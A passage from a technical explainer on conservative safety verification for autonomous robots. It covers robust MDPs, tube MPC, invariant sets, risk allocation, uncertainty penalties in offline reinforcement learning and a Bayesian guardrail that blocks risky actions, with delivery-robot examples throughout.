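Their method compares this loss with the loss from absorbing the segment into others, and picks the option with the smaller loss for each segment. A bad pick makes the set larger but never unsound. In tests on eleven scenarios, Krsmanović and colleagues got tighter sets in almost every case, with about 10% more running time. The exceptions were systems where the method predicted the next step's map poorly.

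*Hamilton-Jacobi* methods avoid carrying shapes forward by solving an equation directly for the boundary of the dangerous region. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) finds a popular set-based tool 1.9 to 3.2 times more conservative than such a method, and attributes the gap to wrapping. The usual drawback of these methods is that they work on a grid, which becomes unmanageable beyond a handful of variables.

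### A parcel that changes weight

The previous remedies deal with the shape of the set at one moment. A model can also include impossible dangers by letting a fixed but unknown fact change from one moment to the next.

Suppose the delivery robot carries a sealed parcel that is either heavy or light. It first goes down a ramp. If the parcel is heavy, the robot can't quite brake in time and rolls past a line at the bottom, but if the parcel is light, it stops before the line. Beyond the line, a strong crosswind topples the robot onto passers-by if the parcel is light but can't move it if the parcel is heavy.

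| Parcel | On the ramp | In the wind | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy throughout | rolls past the line | stays upright | none |
| Light throughout | stops in time | never gets there | none |
| Heavy, then light | rolls past the line | topples | certain |

Harm is impossible in both real cases, but a verifier that picks the worst parcel weight separately at each step will report that harm is certain.

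This is the *rectangular* assumption in robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. In a robust one, these chances are known only to lie within some set, and a plan has to do well under the worst chances in that set. The set is rectangular if the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another, just as the height of a rectangle doesn't depend on where along its width you measure it. Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui built the standard theory on this assumption in 2005.

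Rectangular sets make planning easier because a planner can start from the last step and work backwards, solving a small problem for each state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed plan can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this hardness as the reason researchers commonly assume rectangularity. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that the equation behind the backward calculation typically fails without it.

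The assumption also discards whatever the system could have learned. Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to an agent choosing repeatedly between two doors without knowing which one always leads to a reward. If rewards lose 10% of their value for each step of delay, always taking the right door is worth 4.74. An agent that picks at random once and then acts on what it saw can count on an average of 4.29. If the doors may secretly swap before each visit, that falls to 2.37.

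Whether the assumption is too pessimistic therefore depends on whether the unknown can change. Grand-Clément proves that if the probabilities may vary over time in response to the current state, the worst case is the same as for the rectangular set. The rectangular model is correct for a pedestrian who can turn at any moment, but for parcel weight, brake wear or the toxicity of a molecule, it allows for changes that can't happen.

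When an unknown stays fixed throughout a plan, the verifier can check the plan once for each possible value and keep the worst result. If a parcel has two possible weights, this doubles the computation. Ten unknowns with three values each would need 59,049 checks, so it makes sense to do this only for unknowns that cause rejections when the verifier lets their values change during the plan.

A middle course for occasional disturbances is to extend the previous section's budget to time. The modeller allows at most k departures from the expected behaviour in any one run and adds a counter to the state. Researchers call this the "lightning does not strike twice" model. It needs k + 1 copies of every state, so allowing a wheel to slip on up to three steps out of a hundred only quadruples the number of states. Grand-Clément warns that the agent has to know how many departures have already happened,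 but may be unable to tell this from the states it sees. As with any such budget, k can also be too small if the departures share a cause, such as a wet day.

Some researchers instead build the uncertainty set from a few factors that many states share. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) found that such a set gave a less pessimistic worst case than a rectangular one in its experiments. However, Grand-Clément shows that when rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst case is the same as for the smallest rectangular set containing the original, so sharing factors would not get rid of the parcel that changes weight.

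### Planning to correct course

Even if the verifier adds no error of its own, errors may still grow when the robot follows a fixed list of actions. Suppose the robot can drift sideways by up to 0.1 m per step because of slopes and wheel slip, and the pavement leaves 0.7 m free on each side. If the plan is a list of steering commands, the verifier has to allow for 0.1 m more drift at every step, and it rejects any plan longer than seven steps.

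But the robot will see that it has drifted and steer back. If it corrects half of its deviation at each step, a deviation of x becomes at most 0.5x + 0.1, so the deviation never exceeds 0.2 m, however long the plan is. The verifier can use this limit only if it models the correction instead of treating the plan as a fixed list of actions.

*Tube model predictive control* is a systematic way to do this. The "tube" is the region around the planned path that the system can't leave as long as the corrections work.

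1. Choose a rule for correcting deviations from the planned path.
2. Compute how far the system can stray under that rule, given every permitted disturbance.
3. Shrink the free space by that distance, and shrink the limits on steering and braking by whatever the corrections may need.
4. Find a path that meets the tighter limits.
5. Carry out its first step, measure the new position and plan again.

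The main drawback is in the third step, where the robot must reserve enough steering to move 0.1 m sideways at each time step and can't use that capacity for anything else. The method also depends on the sensors. If they locate the robot only to within 5 cm, it sometimes corrects errors that aren't there, and the tube widens from 0.2 to 0.25 m.

Many versions fix the correcting rule in advance, which can make the tube wider than necessary. Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025), in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, choose the path, the corrections and the bound on the model's error together. This helps because their planner approximates a nonlinear system with a linear one, and the approximation error grows with the square of the distance from the planned path. Halving the tube's width cuts that error to a quarter, which allows a narrower tube. Some earlier methods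 bounded the error afresh at each step, which caused compounding. Leeman and colleagues avoid this by tracking how each disturbance affects all later steps.

In a simulated rocket landing with steerable thrust, the controller stayed within its limits under disturbance and took 19.7 milliseconds per iteration on average, fast enough to run during the descent. The guarantee assumes that the rocket can measure its full state and that no disturbance exceeds the stated bound.

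Other recent work also reduces the tube. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) proves that the smallest tube whose design accounts for feedback is strictly smaller than one designed from the uncorrected errors. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) replaces a single worst-case disturbance bound with separate sets for the disturbances reachable at each stage, which leaves more of the free space usable.

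### Sets the system cannot leave

With the correction included, checking one step is enough to bound the robot's drift over all 10,000 steps. If the deviation is at most 0.2 m now, it is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 m at the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step. The range from −0.2 to 0.2 m is therefore an *invariant set*.

An engineer proposes a set of states and a controller, and checks that the set contains no unacceptable states. The verifier then checks that the controller leads back into the set from every state in it, under every permitted disturbance. This second check does not depend on the length of the horizon.

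It is hard to find a set of states that the system will stay inside, and that is small enough to exclude harm but large enough for the system to do its work. For complicated systems, the sets that engineers can compute are often much smaller than the region that is safe. Without an effective correction, there may be no bounded set. For example, a robot that drifts 0.1 m per step and never steers back will eventually leave any pavement.

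An invariant set also doesn't protect against disturbances larger than the model permits. The set stops the predicted error from growing, but the risk that the model is wrong at some step grows with the horizon. If a gust beyond the limit has a one-in-a-million chance at each step, the chance of at least one such gust over 10,000 steps is about 1%.

Invariant sets are even more useful at the end of a plan. The verifier can require every plan to finish in one, for instance with the robot standing still, if the robot's specification counts that as safe. The robot then carries out one step and looks for a new plan. If it finds none, it can follow the rest of the old plan, which is still valid and ends where the robot can safely stay. So if the first plan passes, there will always be a plan that passes. Control engineers call this *recursive feasibility*, and Leeman and colleagues prove it for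 their controller.

At 2 m/s the robot stops within a second, so the verifier only has to predict pedestrians one second ahead, even if the delivery takes an hour. The price is that each plan has to reach safety within its horizon. Crossing an 8 m road takes four seconds, and the middle of the road is no place to stop. The verifier must then predict traffic for all four seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s covers 60 m. A traffic island halves the time and the clear distance needed. Adding safe places to stop can do more for usefulness than improving the model. (Some tasks have no safe stopping place at all, which is a problem of its own.)

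The planning horizon should be long enough to reach such a place by more than one route. Beyond that, extra steps mainly let errors grow. Growing errors also limit how far ahead anyone should trust a learned model's simulated runs.

### Spending the risk where it is needed

If the specification allows some probability of harm, Δ, the verifier has to divide it among the steps. Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams developed much of the method for doing this in the 2000s. Each step gets its own limit, δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and the limits add up to Δ. The chance that at least one step goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the steps' separate chances, so meeting every limit keeps the total risk within Δ.

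The simplest choice is to give every step the same share of the allowed risk, but this wastes risk on steps where nothing can go wrong. Suppose a robot is allowed a 1% chance of collision over a 1,000-step journey, and its position error is normal with a standard deviation of 10 cm. An equal share of 10⁻⁵ per step requires a clearance of 43 cm everywhere. If only two steps pass close to a wall, each can have nearly 0.5%, and a clearance of 26 cm is enough, which may let the robot use a doorway that would otherwise be too narrow.

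Ono and Williams's *iterative risk allocation* finds such a split automatically. In the version described in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020), it works roughly like this:

1. Split the total risk equally and find a plan.
2. Calculate the actual risk at each step of that plan.
3. Where the actual risk is well below the limit, lower the limit part of the way towards it.
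4. Share the freed risk among the steps that are up against their limits.
5. Plan again, and stop when the plan barely improves.

Each round requires a new plan, so the method takes several times as much computation. The original method also needs a first plan that already meets every limit. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) avoids this requirement by moving risk to the steps that violate their limits, which helps it find an initial acceptable plan.

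*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) optimises the split of the risk budget together with the feedback while the system runs, but this makes the problem nonconvex and harder to solve reliably. For that reason, *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) keeps an equal split for one part of its risk budget and accepts the extra conservatism. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* proves that equal shares give the highest guaranteed chance of getting through every step, if the guarantee at each step holds given success so far, but the advantage is tiny. With a total risk budget of 5% over ten steps, equal shares guarantee 95.1%, and putting the whole budget on one step guarantees 95%.

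In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the true risk under equal shares was far below the permitted risk, while under iterative allocation the two nearly matched. That is the purpose of the method, but it also means that the system now runs a larger risk than before. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) measured both sides of the exchange in a simple planning problem with the same total budget:

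| Split of the risk | Average control input allowed | Average chance of violating the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More risk at later steps | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| Equal | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| More risk at earlier steps | 0.237 | 0.25% |

Moving from equal shares to the best split allowed about 5% more input and raised the chance of a violation by about 40%. An uneven split can easily be worse than an equal one, and the worst one cut the allowed input by nearly a third. Even a good split uses up slack, so an operator should check the tail of the robot's position errors against real data before letting it pass a wall at 26 cm.

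## Penalising predictions the model is unsure of

A planner that uses an uncertainty set guards equally against every world in the set. A planner can instead subtract a penalty from an action's predicted value, with a larger penalty when the prediction is more uncertain. This *uncertainty penalty* is a common form of conservatism in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a program learns a policy from a fixed record of past actions and their results, without trying anything out. Offline learning suits hospitals and car makers, which have plenty of records and good reasons to avoid trial and error.

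### Why the least-known action looks best

A learner without a penalty tends to choose actions whose value it overestimates. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that this happens even when the learner makes only one decision.

Suppose the delivery robot's log covers 21 routes. The robot took one route 100 times, and that route's true average is 1 point per trip. It took the other 20 routes once each, and each has a true average of 0. Single trips vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so the recorded average of the 100 trips is accurate to about 0.1, while a single trip can easily be off by 1 or 2. A learner that picks the route with the highest recorded average will choose one of the 20 inferior routes about 96% of the time. The highest recorded score among those 20 is about 1.9 on average.

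Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduces an error, because estimates for the routes with the least data vary the most and supply most of the extremes. A robot still learning on the street would take the bad route, get a poor result and correct its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction. Longer plans make the problem worse because the data is less likely to cover every situation and action often enough.

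If the learner subtracts three standard errors from each estimate, the familiar route loses 0.3 points and each of the others loses 3. The learner then picks a worthless route only about 0.2% of the time.

### MOPO, MOReL and CQL

Two research groups built this idea into learned world models in May 2020. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proceed roughly as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on the same data. Each predicts the next state and the reward, and also how widely the outcome may vary.
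2. For each state s and action a, let u(s, a) be the largest spread that any of the networks predicts.
3. Replace the predicted reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Run ordinary reinforcement learning inside the model, using the altered rewards.

If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalised total is a lower bound on the reward the policy will really earn. A learner that maximises this bound should do about as well as whoever collected the data, and may do better.

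In one test, Yu and colleagues tried to train a simulated ant to run at an angle of 30 degrees, using records of it running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, while the best run in the data scored 2,312. MBPO, the earlier method that MOPO builds on, has no penalty for uncertainty and scored 14.

*MOReL* (2020), by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a threshold instead of a sliding scale. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical version, which compares the networks' predictions in pairs. If the largest difference exceeds the threshold, the model sends the agent to a state called HALT, which has a negative reward and no way out.

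Suppose a shortcut across an unfamiliar square would gain the delivery robot 10 points and takes three steps, each with u = 2. Under MOPO the penalty is 6λ, so the robot takes the shortcut when λ is 1 and avoids it when λ is 5. Under MOReL with a threshold below 2, the imagined journey ends at the first step into the square, before the robot can collect the points, so it would avoid the shortcut even if the gain were 1,000. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the gradual penalty because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. Some methods still use a hard cutoff. For example, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined runs where they enter an unreliable region.

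*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), or CQL, appeared a month later and does without a world model. It directly learns Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. In the simple form used in *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), the training loss has an extra term:

α × (average Q over actions drawn from a broad range − average Q over actions in the data)

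Minimising this term lowers the values of actions outside the data and raises those of actions in it. The constant α serves the same purpose as λ. CQL can learn a cautious policy, but it doesn't predict the consequences of an action, so a verifier has nothing to check against a safety specification.

These methods can also underestimate value too much. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem by learning from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the rewards the original policy received.

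### A guarantee about reward, not about harm

Jin and colleagues prove a limit on how much a pessimistic learner can lose. The proof takes only a few lines when the learner makes a single choice. Suppose the estimate for each action a is within Γ(a) of that action's true value. The learner picks the action whose estimate minus Γ(a) is highest.

1. The chosen action is truly worth at least its score.
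2. Its score is at least as high as the score of the best action.
3. The best action's score is at most 2Γ(best) below its true value.

The learner therefore loses at most 2Γ(best), however uncertain its predictions for the other actions are. In the example with 21 routes, all the margins hold with about 94% confidence, and if they do, the loss is at most 0.6 points.

For a sequence of decisions, the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins for the decisions the best policy would make. If the data cover that policy well, quadrupling the number of records roughly halves this bound. Jin and colleagues also show that no other method can do much better on a standard class of simplified problems. But if nobody ever tried the best action, its margin is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

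A policy that loses little reward can still cause too much harm. Suppose a delivery earns the robot 1 point and a collision loses it 100. A fast route has a 0.2% chance of collision, so it is worth 0.8 points per trip. A slow route has almost no collisions but is worth only 0.7. An uncertainty penalty corrects for ignorance, so it vanishes when the learner has unlimited data and knows the risk exactly. The learner then correctly chooses the fast route to maximise reward, although that route's collision risk is twenty times a limit of 10⁻⁴.

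The same mathematics can yield a safety proof if the reward measures only harm. Give the agent −1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, end the run at that point, and let u be an upper limit on the share of probability the model misplaces at each step. Ignoring discounting, the lower bound on reward turns into

P(harm) ≤ P(harm predicted by the model) + expected total of u along the plan

Adding up u over the steps of a plan can give a much tighter bound than assuming the largest error at every step. Suppose a plan has 990 familiar steps with u = 10⁻⁸ and 10 unfamiliar ones with u = 10⁻⁶. The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, whereas assuming the larger error throughout gives 10⁻³. A verifier could use this bound if someone could show that u is an upper limit on the model's error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the u they use in practice has no such guarantee.

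### Setting λ

The value that MOPO's theory gives for λ is usually far too large to use. If each step yields a reward between 0 and 1 and rewards lose 1% of their value per step of delay, λ is 99. If the model may misplace 1% of the probability at some step, the penalty there is 0.99, which is nearly the most the step could earn. λ is this large because the theory has to assume that the misplaced probability leads to the worst possible future.

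Practitioners therefore choose λ by experiment. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports results for several values of λ with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy exploited the model's mistakes to earn high rewards in the model. With λ at 2 or above, the policy stayed where the model was confident and became too cautious. A λ of 1 worked well.

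A λ that works well for one system is a poor guide to what will work for another. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the best settings on 12 datasets from three simulated robots. The best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39, while the original MOPO experiments had tested only 1 and 5. The range is wide partly because different measures of uncertainty worked best on different datasets, and these measures have no common scale. Some measures also take the largest value from any network, so adding networks tends to increase the penalty for the same λ.

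A larger penalty sometimes made the robot more useful. Yu and colleagues' version of MOPO was tested on data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and half of that data came from an expert policy. It scored 24 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 56 without the penalty and 112 for copying the actions in the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often can't match an expert whose actions are in its data. Lu and colleagues raised the Hopper score to 106 with a λ of 39, longer imagined runs and more networks. So a poor score doesn't by itself show that the penalty is too strong.

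They also tested how well different measures of uncertainty track the model's real error. One of the best was the standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which combines the networks' disagreement with the spread each one predicts. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.82 on data from other policies. The correlation fell to 0.61 on runs from policies that had learned to exploit the model, so the estimate was less reliable where a planner does the most damage. For Hopper, another simulated robot, the correlation held steady at 0.79.

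Disagreement also misses any mistake that all the networks share. If the delivery robot's log contains no running children, every network may confidently predict that a child will walk. MOPO's own measure has a different fault, because it includes randomness that the model has already learned. A busy crossing stays unpredictable even after a million observations, so the penalty there never goes away. Lu and colleagues worked only with simulations in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, whereas pedestrians can respond differently each time.

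The HALT state described in the MOReL paper does not appear in its published code, and the size of the penalty also seems to differ. Anyone reviewing someone else's system should therefore examine the code that will actually run, as well as the paper.

### Tuning without live trials

Outside a simulator, choosing λ by experiment requires the kind of trials that offline learning is meant to avoid. Researchers commonly train policies with several settings, run each one in the true environment and keep the best. In a simulator this takes only computing time. Lu and colleagues' search began with 20 random settings, and on a real pavement each of those would have been a trial among pedestrians with a λ that nobody had reason to trust.

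Developers can reduce the problem by tuning less. Lu and colleagues also tried a rule that adjusts λ during training until the average penalty on the recorded data is about 1. With the same target and run length for all 12 datasets, the rule got an average score of 49, compared with 34 for MOPO with settings chosen separately for each robot and dataset. A full search for each dataset reached 65. The rule scores lower than a full search, but a developer could use it on a new system without a new round of trials.

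Old records can also help an operator choose λ. The operator can hold back some journeys, preferably ones driven by a different policy, and count how often the model's real error exceeds λu. If this happens often, λ is too small, and if the error never comes close to λu, λ is probably too large. The uncertainty estimates may get worse once a planner starts exploiting the model, so it is sensible to set λ somewhat above the lowest value that passes this test.

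### Why the imagined runs stayed short

A learner can practise inside its model for any number of steps, but small errors build up over a long run. MBPO therefore keeps these runs, called *rollouts*, short by simulating a few steps from one recorded state and then starting again from another. MOPO typically uses one to five steps, and most related methods stay below about twenty.

A short rollout has to end in a guess, though. The value of a run of H steps is

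(imagined rewards over H steps, discounted) + γᴴ × (estimated value of everything afterwards)

where γ is the share of a reward's value that survives one step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the final estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 steps and 0.6% after 512. If that estimate is 50 points too high, a 5-step run passes on more than 47 of them and a 512-step run passes on 0.3. Penalties keep the final estimate down, which is why short rollouts and penalties usually appear together.

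Lu and colleagues had already found that longer rollouts often help when the penalty is also larger. The model's errors within a rollout tended to come in brief spikes from which the rollout could recover, so penalising the spikes made more sense than stopping every rollout early.

### A bandit with one arm in the data

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether learners need the penalty at all. They start with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. One lever pays out half the time. The other may be better or worse, but nobody pulled it during data collection. The agent will get 100 pulls.

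Ni and colleagues trained a set of models on this data. The models agreed about the known arm and disagreed about ten times as much about the unseen one. Suppose their average guess for the unseen arm is 0.6 with a disagreement of 0.3, and for the known arm 0.5 with a disagreement of 0.03. The penalised learner prefers the known arm as soon as

0.6 − 0.3λ < 0.5 − 0.03λ

which means for any λ above about 0.37. From then on it pulls the known arm 100 times out of 100, even if the other arm would have paid every time. It never pulls the other arm, so it never sees anything that could change its mind.

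The alternative is to treat each model as a possible world and maximise the average reward across them. To do this well, the agent needs a memory, so that it can find out which world it is in. It tries the unseen arm for a while and then settles on the better one. A simple rule of this kind is to pull the unseen arm ten times and stay with it if it pays at least six times:

| How often the unseen arm pays | Known arm only, average payouts | Ten trials first, average payouts |
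|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 46 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 50 | 90 |

The trials lose at most about five payouts and can gain 40 or more. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern with their trained agents. They also prove that on lopsided data like this, the averaging approach can beat the worst-case one by a definite margin. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' theorem, which gives no meaningful guarantee here if the unseen arm is the best one.

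### NEUBAY's long rollouts

Ni and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". It works as follows:

1. Train 100 models on the data, with a normalising step inside each network that limits how far the predicted state can move at once.
2. Pick a recorded history and one of the models at random, and keep that model for the entire rollout.
3. Continue the rollout until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data, or until the task ends.
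4. Train a policy with memory on a mixture of real and imagined runs, without subtracting a penalty.

Keeping one model throughout matters for the same reason as keeping the weight of the delivery robot's parcel fixed during a plan.

The algorithm still uses disagreement, but to decide when to end a rollout instead of how much reward to subtract. On most tasks the longer rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps. A seemingly more cautious rule, which ended rollouts at a level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded data exceed, did much worse, and scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets. This happened because the estimate at the end of a short rollout was inflated and nothing else in the algorithm kept the estimates low.

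Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the best average score yet reported on 7 of them, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. Its average was lower than that of the best rival in all four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots, D4RL benchmark | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running robots, NeoRL benchmark | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
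| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the hand and the maze, NEUBAY is compared with the best methods that use a world model. Ni and colleagues call NEUBAY competitive, which is fair for the first group but hard to accept for the last. Results also varied between training runs. One of the record scores, 106 for a walking robot, is an average over six runs with a standard deviation of 23, and an operator would deploy the result of only one run.

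They tuned two settings per dataset in the true environment, as is usual, so dropping λ has not removed the need for live trials. They hope to replace these trials with tests inside the learned models.

### Which data call for a penalty

NEUBAY's success depended on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with a moderate range of behaviour. On medium-quality datasets with a narrow range, it was among the best on only 3 of 15.

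Ni and colleagues also put a penalty back into NEUBAY. On the 12 D4RL running datasets, a light penalty of λ = 0.2 left the average score almost unchanged at 80.4, while λ = 5 reduced it to 57.4. They scaled λ by each dataset's average uncertainty, so these values are not comparable with those for ANYmal or MOPO. The effect varied widely between datasets. A well-chosen penalty raised the score on one narrow Hopper dataset from 54 to 106. In the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, even λ = 0.04 cut the average from 43 to 5.

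The source of the data is a reasonable first guide to whether a penalty will help. If skilled operators produced the data, it already contains good actions, and a penalty that keeps the system close to them gives up little. If the data came from a poor or random policy, a heavy penalty may keep the system just as poor. This rule has exceptions. Hopper's data from a random policy should have favoured NEUBAY, but a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 24.5 to 48.2.

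Later work suggests that long rollouts and penalties can be combined. Ni and colleagues describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, which simulates entire tasks of up to 1,000 steps and keeps an uncertainty penalty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak.

The effect of pessimism also depends on whether it is applied uniformly to equivalent situations. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained networks to control a jointed arm mounted at four points around a circle, then tested them with the arm mounted at other points. When the training values were too low in the same way at all four points, the arm still performed close to its best, even with values understated by about ten times the maximum reward. When the understatement differed between the points, performance was never better than in the uniform case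 and got worse as the pessimism increased. They prove that a learner with mild but uneven pessimism can generalise worse than one with extreme but uniform pessimism.

The delivery robot could easily have this problem. If its log contains many left turns and few right turns, a penalty will make it tend to avoid right turns, although the pavement works the same way in both directions. The operator could add mirror images of the recorded turns. Weltevrede and colleagues found that such copies helped more when used to make the final policy consistent than when only added to the training data. Either way, someone has to check that the symmetry is real. Mirrored records would be dangerous at a road crossing, because traffic keeps to one side.

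### When a trial can kill

Exploration looks harmless in the bandit example because the worst result of a pull is no payout. Suppose instead that the unseen arm works 90% of the time and kills someone the other 10%. The chance of at least one death in ten trials is then about 65%, and the agent learns that the arm is dangerous only after someone has died.

Averaging over models can also approve such a trial in advance. If 95 of 100 models predict that an action gains 10 points and the other 5 predict a loss of 100, the average is a gain of 4.5 points and the agent goes ahead. A verifier that had to cover all 100 models would refuse. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit the agent to adapt during use, and suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical. A penalty makes such trials less attractive but doesn't set a limit on their risk. (Guardrails that weigh hypotheses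 by evidence can apply a limit of that kind, and come next.)

A better approach is to let the delivery robot explore only actions that have already passed the safety check. It could try an unfamiliar pavement, at a speed that is safe even if a child runs at it, to learn whether the route saves time, but it shouldn't test whether cyclists will swerve around it.

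## Filtering actions through cautious hypotheses and asking for help

An action can score well on average across 100 models even if five of them predict that it will be disastrous. To prevent such an action from being taken, a *guardrail* checks every proposed action at run time and blocks any whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, a guardrail does not take reward into account.

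World models can all fit the evidence and still disagree about how risky an action is. Suppose one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote among the models gives the wrong answer if the correct model is in the minority. Using the highest risk estimate never understates the danger, but it gives an implausible model as much influence as a well-supported one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses the highest risk estimate among the models that are still plausible.

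### How the guardrail decides

A *theory* here is a complete candidate for the world model. The guardrail works like this:

1. List the theories and give each a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. After each observation, multiply every theory's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1 again. The result is the theory's posterior weight.
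3. Sort the theories from likeliest to least likely. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all likelier theories.
4. Find the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts for the proposed action. Block the action if this exceeds C.

If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate in step 4 is never lower than the true probability of harm for any action at any time.

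The proof depends on how far the true theory's weight can fall. That weight tends to rise, because the true theory generated the data, but an unlucky run of observations can push it down. Bengio and colleagues compare 1 divided by this weight, which doesn't rise on average, to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and come out ahead on average. So the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, it is also above α, so step 3 keeps the theory.

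The observations don't have to be independent, so the guarantee holds even if the agent changes its behaviour as it learns. But the guarantee only applies if the true theory is on the list. Otherwise the weight moves to whichever wrong theory fits the data best.

This fits the harm budget from earlier. Over n actions,

P(harm) ≤ nC + δ + P(the true theory is not on the list)

To keep the total over 1,000 actions to 10⁻⁴, an operator could set C at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and δ at 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the third term would then have to be zero.

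### Four theories about passers-by

Suppose the delivery robot has four theories about the people on its pavement and three ways to get past someone. The percentages under each action are probabilities of harm.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Largest α that keeps it | Squeeze past at 2 m/s | Far side at 2 m/s | Crawl at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone walks straight | 60% | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
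| Some people swerve | 30% | 0.33 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Children run out | 8% | 0.082 | 3% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| People jump out to test the robot | 2% | 0.02 | 5% | 4% | 0.5% |

The third column is each theory's weight divided by the running total, for example 8/98 for the running children. With C at 0.1%, lowering α removes the actions one at a time:

| α | Theories kept | Actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
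| 0.5 | 1 | all three |
| 0.2 | 2 | far side, crawl |
| 0.05 | 3 | crawl |
| 0.01 | 4 | none |

A simpler guardrail would use the weighted average of the four predictions, which puts the risks at 0.95%, 0.16% and 0.02%, and would pass only the crawl. This is stricter than the α rule when α is 0.2 and more lenient when α is 0.01, so whether taking the worst case is more cautious than averaging depends on how many theories the α rule keeps.

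Raising C to 0.5% would let the robot crawl even with all four theories included. But C is the amount of risk people have agreed to bear, and raising it would also allow actions that carry five times that risk under every theory. If one implausible theory is causing the refusals, the operator should look at α or at the evidence for that theory.

If the four theories began with equal weights, 95% confidence in the guarantee requires an α below 0.0125. The guardrail then keeps all four, and the robot is stuck. Accepting 80% confidence would allow an α just under 0.05, and the robot could crawl. Gathering evidence is better than accepting lower confidence. Suppose the last theory predicts that one person in a hundred jumps in front of a moving robot, and the others predict that nobody does. After 100 people have passed a moving robot without jumping, that theory's weight is down to about 0.7%.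 At an α of 0.012, the guardrail drops it and allows crawling at the original 95% confidence. But a parked robot can't collect this evidence, so someone else has to drive it.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game where reward conflicts with safety. The agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has a random subset of ten features, and the agent can see which ones. A hidden list determines which features count toward reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all theories start with equal weight.

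They ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails:

- **The cheat** knows the true theory. It had almost no explosions when C was small.
- **The average** uses the weighted average of all the theories. It had no explosions when C was small and frequent ones when C was larger, and it generally earned less than the cheat.
- **The α rule** blocked almost everything when α was near 0, even with a larger C. When α was near 1 it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. In between it performed much like the average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.
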